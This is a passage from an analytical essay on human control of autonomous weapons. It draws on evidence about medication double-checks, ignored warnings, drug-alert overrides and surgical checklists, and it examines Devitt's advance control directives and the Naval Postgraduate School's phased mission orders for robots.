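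Hospitals offer a useful comparison because many require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) reviewed the research and found only limited evidence. A later review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019), found 13 studies, ten observational and three randomised. At least four of the 13 compared one checker with two.

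| Study | Design | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian geriatric wards, 1992 | Randomised trial, 129,234 doses | 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse, 2.12 with two | Some errors came to light only through voluntary reports |
| American hospital, 2016 | Randomised trial, 5,238 insulin injections | Odds of an error 15% lower with two nurses, not statistically significant | Nurses who double-checked reported their own errors, while researchers searched records for the others |
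| Simulated patient, 2018 | Randomised trial, 43 pairs of nurses | 9% caught a wrong dose with a single check, 33% with a double check; for a wrong drug, 54% and 100% | Small, and the two groups gave different drugs |
| Finnish hospital, 2015 | Observation of 1,058 doses | Odds of an error 56% lower with a double check | Not randomised |

Koyama and colleagues rated only three of the 13 studies as good. Of these, the Finnish study found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, the simulation found no significant overall benefit, and the third did not make the comparison. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that there was insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. This is not evidence that it fails, and most of the results in the table lean in its favour.

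The simulation in Douglass, Elder and Watson's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) is probably the most relevant to weapons. Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) define a check as comparing information from two sources, such as a prescription and a label, and distinguish it from critical thinking. They classify detecting the wrong dose in this trial as critical thinking, because the prescription itself was wrong for the patient's weight. Two-thirds of the double-checking group missed the wrong dose.

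A second officer can compare the coordinates on the screen with the target's and confirm that they match. But deciding whether to break the law of armed conflict is more like questioning a prescription, because the officer has no correct answer to check the decision against. A second person may well add less here than the hospital studies suggest.

The hospital evidence also depends on what the second nurse does. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses made an independent one for only 36, or 1%. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other. Double-checking had no significant association with errors where the hospital required it (odds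 ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Because so few checks were independent, this result counts against primed checking but leaves independent checking largely untested.

Where the check was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and errors were less likely (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses who did the check may have asked a colleague because they had a real doubt. They may also have been more careful nurses, in which case the check itself accounts for less of the difference.

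*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes how primed checks develop. Nurses on children's wards needed two signatures but lacked the people and time for independent checks. They settled on a process that complied formally but that the paper calls "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had been right on Wednesday.

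A second checker can also make the first less careful. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, warn that the practice may shift responsibility between the two nurses and reduce each one's attention, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work. As a hypothetical example, suppose that an operator working alone would wrongly approve 10 of every 100 unjustified releases. If an equally reliable superior judged each case independently, both would wrongly approve only about one. If the superior always agreed with the operator, the figure would stay at 10, and it could rise to, say, 15 if the operator also became less careful because a superior would review each case.

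The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) was more favourable. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, it agreed that good studies were lacking but urged hospitals to keep using independent checks judiciously. That advice suits an override, which should be rare enough for a careful second opinion. Time could still be a problem. A double check in the children's hospital took 6.4 minutes on average, and an operator watching a target drive away would be tempted to tell the superior what to approve.

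The choice of the immediate superior is also questionable. A superior can easily refuse an operator's request, but the attack may have been the superior's idea. If the person who ordered the Apache pilot to kill the wounded man had held the second key, the pilot's obedience would have been enough to satisfy the two-person rule. A better second person would be an officer outside that chain of command who sees the target and the rules the attack would violate before learning what the operator wants.

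### Whether the override should exist

Arkin and colleagues take their case for the override from *Just and Unjust Wars*, by the philosopher Michael Walzer. Walzer describes four ways people can treat the laws of war: ignore them when breaking them seems useful, let them erode because their cause feels urgent, obey them whatever the consequences, or override them only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". Arkin and colleagues want the robot to obey the laws whatever the consequences, and would let only people make an exception for catastrophe. Walzer holds that the victims keep their rights even in a catastrophe, and that whoever overrides those rights must bear the guilt.

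The release procedure does not apply that very high standard. The operator has to acknowledge each violation, but neither person has to name the catastrophe that the attack would prevent. A catastrophe of that size would rarely depend on one drone's shot, and leaders facing one would probably have other weapons without an ethical governor.

A more practical argument for the override is that the governor may have incorrect information. If an old map shows a cemetery where the enemy has since built a barracks, attacking the barracks may be lawful. But then people need a way to correct the map, after which the governor can apply the rules again. An officer determined to attack could falsify the correction, so corrections would also need a second person and a record. Still, they would let people fix a mistake without allowing them to set aside the law.

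Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the release override, so that operators cannot use it to violate the laws of war. They add that the system could then err only by not firing, but the governor could still permit an attack on farmers whom the robot had mistaken for fighters. Still, leaving out the override would fit better with their view that a robot may refuse an unethical order, since such a refusal means little if two people can cancel it. The emergency stop should stay in any case, because the operator may be the only one who notices such a mistake.

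## Experiments on agreements, warnings and checklists

Researchers have studied steps similar to Georgia Tech's clicks and ticks with students, paid online workers, doctors and surgical teams.

### Accepting terms unread

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The sign-up page let participants accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did so. Everyone then had to view the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, with a median of about 14 seconds, and 93% agreed. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% missed these clauses.

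The reading times are better evidence of whether students read the terms than the rate of agreement is. A student who found the clause about the child could reasonably have agreed anyway, because no court would enforce it, but nobody can read 16 minutes of text in 14 seconds. The few who refused had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms. Reading may have given them a reason to refuse, or warier people may read more.

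*Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (2022) reports a repeat of the study with 500 Americans aged 50 or over. The researchers told participants that they were evaluating the site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards. This time 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% accepted terms that demanded a kidney or another "redundant organ". Yet in a 2019 Pew survey by Auxier and colleagues, 65% of Americans over 50 said they read privacy policies. Asking operators whether they read the rules is therefore unlikely to reveal much about whether they did.

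Part of the problem is length. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which almost 80% of the 64 people who received a checkbox and a link agreed without opening the policy. Other participants saw the policy itself, which was only 451 words long, and spent close to a minute on it, roughly half the time a careful reader would need. People shown NameDrop's terms spent about 5% of the time needed to read them carefully.

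An operator about to launch an armed robot has much better reasons to read the screen than a student joining a social network. The operator is trained and may face discipline for a mistake, and the Georgia Tech prototype puts each obligation on its own screen in plain text. The NameDrop percentages therefore cannot predict how many soldiers would skip the rules. However, both groups want to get past the screen to something else. Obar (2016), in a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, quotes a participant who wanted to sign up "as quick as possible" because friends used the site. An operator with troops waiting for support may feel a similar hurry.

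### Warnings that people stop noticing

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested whether a better-designed step would help. They hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to review three games. The third game appeared to need a Microsoft plug-in, and a window that looked like part of Windows asked for permission to install it. The window named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others, a misspelling that should have put them off.

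The 2,277 people who reached the window each saw one of 12 designs. In the design closest to an ordinary acknowledgement step, participants were asked to look at the publisher's name and click OK before they could install. Another design highlighted the name and disabled the install button for five seconds. In the most demanding design, participants had to retype the name without copying and pasting.

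| Step before installing | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" and could not identify the publisher | Installed from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 51% | 63% |
| Click OK | 55% | 46% | 68% |
| Highlight and five-second delay | 31% | 15% | 60% |
| Retype the name | 32% | 8% | 60% |

Clicking OK made little difference. The delay and the retyping each roughly halved the share of people who installed the suspicious software, and hardly changed the share who installed the genuine software.

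Noticing the false name did not always stop people, though. In the retyping group, 31 people installed the suspicious software, and 23 of them could identify the publisher afterwards. In pilot tests, people who spotted the error and installed the software anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. An operator might accept a dubious obligation for a similar reason, trusting the ethical governor to prevent anything terrible.

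Retyping can also deter people from approving harmless requests. In a second experiment with 573 people, a game requested access either to a harmless cookie or to every file on the computer. Retyping the request cut the share who granted access to all their files from 51% to 7%, but also cut the share who allowed the cookie from 57% to 23%. These figures are rough because the retyping groups had only about 30 people each, but the step seems to have worked partly by being a nuisance. A similar step could make operators turn down sound missions or look for a way around it.

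The third experiment examined habituation. For two and a half minutes, participants repeatedly dismissed the same window, which included a line counting their dismissals. Then that line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of people with the ordinary window responded the first time the instruction appeared, compared with 15% with bright yellow text on black, 59% with the highlight and delay, and about 73% with retyping. More people may have noticed the instruction than these figures suggest, since one participant reported carrying on because the task was fun. But people who found the retyping annoying had more reason to look for a way out.

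Every group in that experiment had seen the window many times, so the researchers could not measure how much harm the repetition did. *Harder to Ignore?* (2014) added groups with little repetition. When the window had no special design, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Repetition had no such effect on the two designs that forced people to interact with the changed line. An acknowledgement step could likewise make operators do something with the new words, such as typing the number of passengers stated in a changed rule about trucks.

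These sessions lasted minutes, whereas Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 students for three weeks while they downloaded apps to their own phones. The researchers told them never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions, such as deleting photos or recording sound at any time. They had the students pass a quiz on these permissions first, and warned them in the instructions that they might lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

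At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. Three weeks later, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing colours, symbols or animations rejected 76%. When asked at the end how much each permission worried them, the students rated the forbidden ones 6 out of 7 on average. They apparently still knew that these permissions were dangerous, but acted on that knowledge less often.

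The researchers' explanation is habituation, and the better results with changing warnings support it. But the students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule, since their photos were still there the next morning. Operators could learn the same from a long run of uneventful missions, and changing the colour of the screen would do little to prevent that.

Brain scans suggest that people start to lose attention to warnings almost at once. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found a large drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centres the second time people saw a warning. Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and found that the response partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over the week. Operators might therefore pay slightly more attention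 to warnings if they run one mission a day than if they run ten in one shift, although rating pictures of warnings in a scanner is very different from running missions.

The timing of a warning also affects whether people heed it. Slides from a talk at USENIX, a computing association, report that people disregarded security messages 80% of the time when the messages interrupted an activity such as typing or watching a video, and 36% of the time when they arrived at better moments. This is a problem for the two-trigger override, because its warning has to arrive in the middle of an attack.

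### When ignoring an alert is right

Doctors are a closer match for trained operators than students are. When doctors order drugs by computer, the software warns them about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations, and they can usually override the warning. A high override rate does not by itself show that they have stopped paying attention. Suppose 90 of every 100 warnings are irrelevant to the patient. A doctor who considers each one carefully will override those 90, while a doctor who never reads them will override all 100, including the ten that mattered.

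In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In the studies that judged the overrides, reviewers compared the doctors' reasons with guidelines and patients' charts, and found between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. For allergy alerts, 63.4% to 100% of overrides were judged appropriate, compared with 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Doctors are unlikely to differ that much between hospitals, so the result must also depend on which alerts a hospital switches on and how strictly the reviewers judge. All five studies that examined harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

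*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied drug interaction alerts in American primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure or heart damage. Prescribers who override less often might have a better record, so the 68.2% does not apply to everyone in those practices.

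A Japanese hospital made drug alerts much harder to override, with a procedure that resembles the Georgia Tech rule that two people must release the weapon. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied alerts about drug combinations that the manufacturers' leaflets advised against or prohibited. To override an alert, a doctor had to contact a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, and select a reason. Excluding repeats, doctors overrode 111 of the 170 alerts in a year (65.3%).

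These doctors must have known about the warning, because they had to ask for the password. The researchers found no recorded harm from the overridden combinations up to 28 months later, so many of the overrides may have been sensible, though 111 cases with no comparison group are weak evidence. Doctors cancelled the other 59 orders, some of them for high-risk combinations. The password made it hard to override by reflex, but the hospital learned almost nothing about why doctors overrode the warning, because they nearly always selected "others" when required to give a reason. An investigator would learn just as little from the log of a released weapon if it listed "other" beside each violated prohibition.

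Clinicians override some alerts less than half the time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined an alert that appears when a patient's genes make common painkillers riskier. Clinicians overrode it in 882 of 2,361 cases (37%), and the rate did not change significantly between 2020 and 2024. Of the overrides, 845 concerned patients with earlier use of these painkillers on record. For patients without such a record, clinicians overrode only about 4% of alerts. They seem to have relied on what they knew about the patient, rightly or wrongly, rather than dismissing the alert automatically.

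The number of false alarms probably explains much of the difference. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that could prevent harm. The same could happen with an ethical governor. If it blocked nine lawful attacks for every unlawful one, operators would come to see the release procedure as a way to correct a faulty machine, and would probably still see it that way when the block was correct.

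People who accept an alert don't always go on to comply with it. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022) reports that many physicians who cancelled an order after an alert later ordered the same drug again. The researchers therefore had to count an identical order within 48 hours as an override. Anyone who evaluates an acknowledgement step should likewise check what operators do afterwards.

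### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is more demanding than a warning. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, introduce themselves by name, and check that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics.

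*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, rich and poor. The study compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

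Many health authorities then adopted the checklist, and Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption with a similar number in the three months after. Complications hardly changed, and the adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03).

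One explanation is that many surgical teams in Ontario did not really use the checklist. Leape argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the study, that this was probably the case, even though hospitals reported very high compliance. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found a similar gap between records and practice at an American children's hospital. Its records showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist before the first cut, but in the 142 operations they watched, no team completed every item, and teams carried out 4 of the 13 items on average.

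Results from a Dutch hospital also fit this explanation. Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality*, found much lower odds of death among patients whose teams completed the whole checklist (odds ratio 0.44), but no improvement among those whose teams completed only part of it (1.09). However, teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when patients are also more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but such adjustments are rarely perfect.

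Study design could also explain some of the gap. The eight hospitals had volunteered, knew that researchers were watching, and were not compared with hospitals without the checklist, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Ontario's study also had no such comparison group, and three months may be too short for teams to change how they work. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introducing the checklist to surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals in random order. The fall in deaths was not significant overall, but complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, which makes it hard to dismiss the 2009 result as a trend that would have occurred without the checklist.

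Ontario's patients also started with less than half the risk of death of those in the eight hospitals. Low risk makes a benefit harder to detect, but this study was large enough to detect a big one. If the checklist had halved deaths, as it nearly did in 2009, there would have been roughly 380 fewer in the three months after adoption, and the confidence interval rules out a reduction close to that size. So low risk could explain the result only if the checklist prevents a smaller share of deaths where care is already good. That is plausible, because a team that always remembers antibiotics doesn't benefit from a reminder to give them.

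Weak implementation probably explains the most, but all three explanations can be true at once. Checklists also have an advantage over a screen of rules, because many items prompt somebody to act immediately, such as by giving an antibiotic, while an operator who confirms a prohibition only has to remember it. The lesson from Levy and colleagues carries over most directly. Military commanders who require an acknowledgement step and count the ticks will very likely record 100% completion, whatever operators do at the console.

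### Repeating a rule and answering questions about it

A read-back requires more than ticking a box because the receiver has to repeat the content of the message. *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) covers 822 calls in which laboratory staff reported test results and asked the listener to repeat them. The read-backs exposed 29 errors, a rate of 3.5%. Most of these would have gone unnoticed if the listeners had only said "understood".

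Pilots already read back restrictions in close air support, in which aircraft attack targets near friendly troops. A controller, usually on the ground, gives the pilot a nine-line briefing. Under the American joint manual *Close Air Support*, the pilot must repeat the target's elevation, its location and any restrictions, and the controller corrects mistakes. A restriction might set the direction of attack so that a bomb that overshoots does not land on friendly troops. This readback is probably the nearest existing practice to an operator acknowledging a prohibition before an attack. Unlike with the Georgia Tech screens, the pilot repeats only the details that would be most dangerous to get wrong, and does so to a person who knows the correct answers.

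A read-back catches errors in transmission but not in the original message. In Afghanistan in December 2001, an American air controller changed the battery in his GPS receiver, which then displayed his own position instead of the target's. He passed on those coordinates, and the bomb killed three American soldiers, as Loeb reported in the Washington Post in *"Friendly Fire" Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (2002). A perfect read-back would have confirmed the wrong location. Similarly, an operator could repeat word for word a rule about targets "near" a cemetery and still have the wrong distance in mind.

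Teach-back asks people to explain a message in their own words. Doctors use it to check whether patients have understood their treatment. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (Fink, Prochazka and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial with 575 patients at American veterans' hospitals. All went through a computerised consent process, and half also repeated back key information about their operation. Those patients scored 71.4% on a later comprehension test, against 68.2% for the others. The difference was statistically significant but small, and both groups still got more than a quarter of the test wrong.

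Operators might gain more, because they already know the vocabulary and have a narrower set of rules to explain. But somebody has to judge the explanation, and a busy superior may accept a vague one, just as nurses came to accept primed double checks.

Short comprehension questions are easier to mark and to build into software. They should ask the operator to predict what the machine will do. For the invented patrol in which the robot must engage crowded trucks after dark, one question could be, "A truck carrying eight farm workers approaches at nine in the evening. What will the robot do?" An operator who has clicked past the new rule will probably answer that the robot won't fire, and will then learn that it will. Answering correctly requires picturing the farm workers, which gives the operator a reason to object that the rule's wording alone might not.

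An operator who guesses between "fire" and "hold fire" will be right half the time. Asking four such questions would reduce the chance of guessing them all correctly to about 6%, but if the software allows unlimited attempts, the operator can keep guessing until they pass. Operators would also memorise the answers if the questions never changed, so the questions should be about whatever is new in tonight's rules.

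A test before the first mission is not enough either. All the students in Vance and colleagues' experiment had passed a quiz on the four forbidden permissions, but by the end those who saw unchanging warnings still installed nearly half of the apps that requested those permissions. Puscas argues that an interface can be an effective means of control only if it is easy to use and its operators are adequately trained. The students had a simple interface and knew which permissions were forbidden, so these two conditions may not be enough when a task becomes routine.

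No participant in these studies was asked to accept rules of engagement. A direct test would give trained operators the same simulated patrol for several weeks and then change one rule. Some operators would acknowledge the new rule by ticking a box, some by reading it back to a person, and others by answering a question about it. The new rule should be lawful for half the operators and plainly mistaken for the rest, and all of them should have a working way to refuse, so that the researchers can learn both who notices the change and who refuses to launch.

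## Two proposals for approving a mission in advance

Warnings and comprehension questions help only if operators have time to think about them. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders do this thinking well before the mission. She models this on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would want or refuse if they became unable to decide. A commander would write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system and answer for what the system did under it. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have also worked on how to write a robot's orders so that both the robot and the officer who approves them can read them.

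### Machines that outrun human attention

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, starts from three situations in which people cannot usefully supervise a machine while it acts. Software that counters a cyberattack may respond faster than anyone can follow. An underwater vehicle on a long surveillance mission may do so little that its supervisor's attention drifts. A swarm may act in too many places at once for a person to follow, even if they could follow any single robot in it.

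Devitt's remedy is to change the speed of the mission in simulation. Commanders would watch the cyber defence in slow motion and work through each decision. They would watch the underwater voyage sped up, so that weeks of empty sea became a short series of events. For a swarm, engineers would run many tests at full speed and show commanders the range of results. She contrasts this with most research on the problem, which tries to keep operators alert during the real operation, for example by redesigning the interface.

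The commander can then decide without time pressure and consult experts, a big advantage over an operator with five minutes until launch. But as with any approval before launch, the commander has to rely on forecasts.

### What the directive contains

Devitt suggests nine kinds of content and leaves the details to each country. The right column of the table contains invented examples for an armed underwater vehicle that guards the approach to a harbour for ten days, mostly out of radio contact.

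| Content | What a commander might write |
|---|---|
| Capability | The battery lasts 12 days. The sonar can tell a submarine from a surface ship at up to two kilometres |
| Operating context | The water is at least 30 metres deep, and no ferry route crosses the area |
| Authorised missions and their limits | Track any submarine, and disable hostile ones inside the marked area |
| Legal duties and other governance | The law of armed conflict and the operation's rules of engagement |
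| Commander's goals, values and attitude to risk | Let a submarine escape rather than risk hitting a civilian vessel |
| Lines of responsibility | The manufacturer answers for the functions it designed, and the commander for the behaviour they authorised |
| Safety procedures | The weapon stays locked until the vehicle reaches the area |
| Damaged vehicles | Surface, transmit a position and wait for a navy ship |
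| Records | Log every sonar contact and every decision for later review |

An operator who clicks through the Georgia Tech rules learns what the robot must and must not do. The directive also records the assumptions behind the rules, such as the absence of ferries, and which mistakes the commander thinks would be worse.

Devitt wants the officer who signs the directive to know the system intimately. She suggests that more senior commanders may need only a summary of the directive, though they would accept ultimate responsibility for using the system. That seems risky, because a summary of the harbour directive could easily leave out the assumption about ferries, and an admiral would then accept responsibility for a danger nobody had told them about.

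She claims that if a use of an autonomous weapon is justified, the commander should set out the justification in a directive that others can examine. She does not claim that a directive makes any particular weapon acceptable. Her less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes that disable a ship, and defences against cyberattacks.

### Preparation and the signature

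A valid medical directive requires more than a "yes" or "no" to a treatment. A directive loses validity if doctors gave the patient misleading or incomplete information and the patient would otherwise have chosen differently. Drawing on Chan's 2018 book about advance directives, Devitt adds that a directive carries more legal weight when the patient understood the options and discussed them with a medical team repeatedly rather than once. Also citing Chan, she warns against making serious decisions through a "box ticking ritual".

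Devitt applies the same reasoning to commanders. Like Matthias, she thinks people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and are free to decide. A commander who received only the facts that suited someone else's agenda does not meet these conditions, whatever they signed. Devitt uses the term "cooked apple" for an otherwise sane and rational soldier whose role in a complicated decision system has shrunk until they no longer understand or control what happens. She thinks such a soldier is not responsible for the decision.

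Two commanders could sign identical copies of the harbour directive. The first might have spent three weeks in simulation, seen the vehicle mistake a ferry for a submarine in shallow water, and moved the boundary of the area into deeper water. The second might have received the finished document an hour before launch. Their signatures would look the same, but only the first commander could have foreseen an attack on a ferry.

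In Devitt's proposal, a team of lawyers, engineers, simulation experts, decision scientists and experienced operators would prepare with the commander by trying out many scenarios and deciding what the machine may do in each. The commander would need to reason about hypothetical situations and probabilities, and to know how the machine makes decisions and what makes it stop. Devitt thinks tests could measure these abilities, including some specific to the mission. Such tests would be similar to the comprehension questions described earlier, with answers taken from the simulator.

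Devitt describes a simulation tool that makes sensors inaccurate and delays or corrupts messages in an American military wargame. A commander could use something similar to find out how the underwater vehicle behaves when its sonar is wrong. The tool was still unfinished, and she offers it only as a sign that such preparation is feasible.

She expects the first directive for a weapon to be laborious and later ones to be easier, because militaries would build up a library of documents and simulation data. Reusing this material could also bring back formal compliance, since a commander approving the twentieth harbour patrol may sign last month's directive with only the date changed.

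### What medical directives have achieved

Advance care directives emerged in the 1970s to help patients refuse unwanted treatment, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, near the end of life. Devitt, relying on a 2020 article by Morrison in the *Journal of Palliative Medicine*, reports that they have been of some use, for instance to people with dementia and to elderly New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. But she also cites a "wealth of evidence" that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition can change quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover all the combinations of illness, prognosis and treatment that may follow. She says militaries should take this evidence seriously because war is also confusing and unpredictable.

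She replies that people can restrict a machine in ways they cannot restrict a patient's circumstances. Planners may be able to find a limited set of functions whose results they are willing to accept. The machine will not change its mind about the agreement or go beyond the actions they authorised.

Some medical directives fail because doctors or relatives do not follow them. A machine that can do only what its commander authorised would largely avoid this kind of failure, provided its software works. Other directives fail because they do not fit what happened, and following them strictly makes things worse. A doctor who reads "no ventilator" may realise that the patient was thinking of terminal cancer, not a week of pneumonia, and can ask the family. The underwater vehicle cannot work out that its commander would never have wanted an attack while a ferry was sheltering nearby.

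Devitt's reply is therefore most convincing for machines with narrow jobs in simple surroundings. If a vehicle may attack only submarines, in deep water that is closed to other traffic, its commander has fairly few situations to imagine. But nobody could list everything that an armed ground robot might meet in a town. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, in which a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. Unlike soldiers, a machine can abandon a failing plan only in ways that somebody has provided for.

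The analogy is also weak on consent, and better planning cannot fix this. A patient's directive has authority because it concerns the patient's own body, whereas a commander's directive mostly puts other people at risk, including the ferry's passengers, who have not agreed to anything. Devitt discusses the related objection that commanders are not in physical danger from what they sign, and answers that they still risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having been involved in something they believe was wrong. These risks may make commanders more careful, but the passengers still have not consented. The medical comparison supports Devitt's demand for information and preparation, but a commander's authority to use force has to come from the law and the chain of command.

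### Orders as goals with constraints

Brutzman, Blais, Davis and McGhee published the Naval Postgraduate School's approach in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (2018). Brutzman, Blais and Wu developed it further in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2020), as part of a project with the weapons manufacturer Raytheon, which funded the work and employed Wu.

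The approach grew out of experience with two robot submarines. The school tested the six-foot Phoenix at sea in the mid-1990s. Its control program chose its actions by reasoning from logical rules. Phoenix performed well, but the researchers realised that they could not, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they used a simpler kind of logic with a limited number of states and checked every possible outcome. Neither submarine had ethical constraints in its software. In the early 2010s, the researchers began to think that larger and more powerful robots would need them.

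In the resulting method, planners divide a mission into phases, each with one or more goals, such as finding a lifeboat. They also attach constraints, such as a safe zone or a period during which the robot has permission to act. Each phase can end in three ways:

- Success means that the robot has achieved the goal, and it usually goes on to the next phase.
- Failure means that it could not achieve the goal. It might then try to fix the problem or move to a fallback.
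- An exception means that the robot has violated a constraint or is about to. It might then hold its position and wait for instructions.

Separating failures from exceptions keeps a robot from persisting when that would be dangerous. A robot that fails to reach a lifeboat because of a strong current can sensibly try another route, but one that stops because its propeller would endanger people in the water should not simply try again.

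The officer can follow the phases on a diagram, where arrows show the different outcomes. Planners write the same mission in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured format with terms close to ordinary naval vocabulary. Software can convert the orders into commands for many kinds of robot. Other software checks the orders for gaps and contradictions. Finally, the planners simulate the mission, which can reveal flaws the earlier checks missed, and revise the orders if necessary.

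Limiting each phase to three outcomes makes the orders easier to review. A mission with six phases has at most 18 arrows, and an officer can look at each one. If the robot went through all six phases regardless of the outcome of each, the outcomes could combine in 3⁶ = 729 ways, too many for a person to read, though a computer could easily run them all.

The method should also help with vague rules, like the one about targets "near" a cemetery. Brutzman and colleagues want tasks to have unambiguous, measurable criteria, so "near" would have to be replaced with a number that the officer can see. But the checks cannot show whether the orders are wise. For example, an order to sink every vessel in a bay could be complete and free of contradictions.

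### A sailor overboard and a hospital ship

*Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) describes a mission in which a flying drone or robot boat helps a ship's crew rescue a sailor. The robot launches and goes straight to the sailor's best known location. If the position is unknown or intermittent, the robot searches for the sailor and marks the spot. It then tracks the sailor until rescuers arrive or something else takes over, and heads for its own pickup point. If the mission succeeds, the robot halts, ready for recovery. If an unexpected problem occurs, it halts and awaits further orders.

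In the 2020 version, the robot works close to the ship. A supervisor can order it to stand off if it gets in the rescuers' way, or take manual control. With a supervisor available, the robot can reasonably respond to a problem by waiting for orders. Brutzman and colleagues also describe a mission to track a lifeboat beyond the horizon, where communications may fail. For that mission, the planners have to decide beforehand what the robot should do if nobody answers.

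Their most difficult mission tests whether an enemy can trick the robot into committing a war crime. A robot patrolling around a group of ships detects signals typical of a warship, but they are coming from a hospital ship. The enemy has arranged this to provoke an attack.

Brutzman and colleagues compare two sets of orders. Under the first, the robot attacks as soon as it detects the threat and hits a ship that the law protects. Under the second, the robot must first combine its information to classify the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. A person must then confirm the classification and authorise lethal force. Without that authorisation, the robot holds its fire, reports the threat and starts searching for whoever is behind it.

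This is a good argument for human confirmation at the time of an attack, but a weaker one for approving attacks in advance, because the approved orders protected the hospital ship by leaving the decision to fire until later. Brutzman and colleagues also allow people to authorise lethal force beforehand and store the authorisation in the robot's memory. If the robot in this scenario had carried such an authorisation, the patients' lives would have depended on its classification of the ship, which the enemy was trying to corrupt. The planners also invented both the trick and the defence, so a successful simulation is little evidence that the defence would work against tricks they did not think of.

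### What the approving officer has to know

Brutzman and colleagues propose a simple test for a set of orders. The officer should be able to say, "Yes, I understand and approve this human-robot mission", or say that their own team could carry out the mission itself. If the officer cannot understand the orders, the planners should assume that the orders are badly defined and clarify them. This is a healthy approach because it gives a confused officer a respectable reason to send the orders back. But an officer who says they understand the orders may still be mistaken, just as one who clicks "next" may be.

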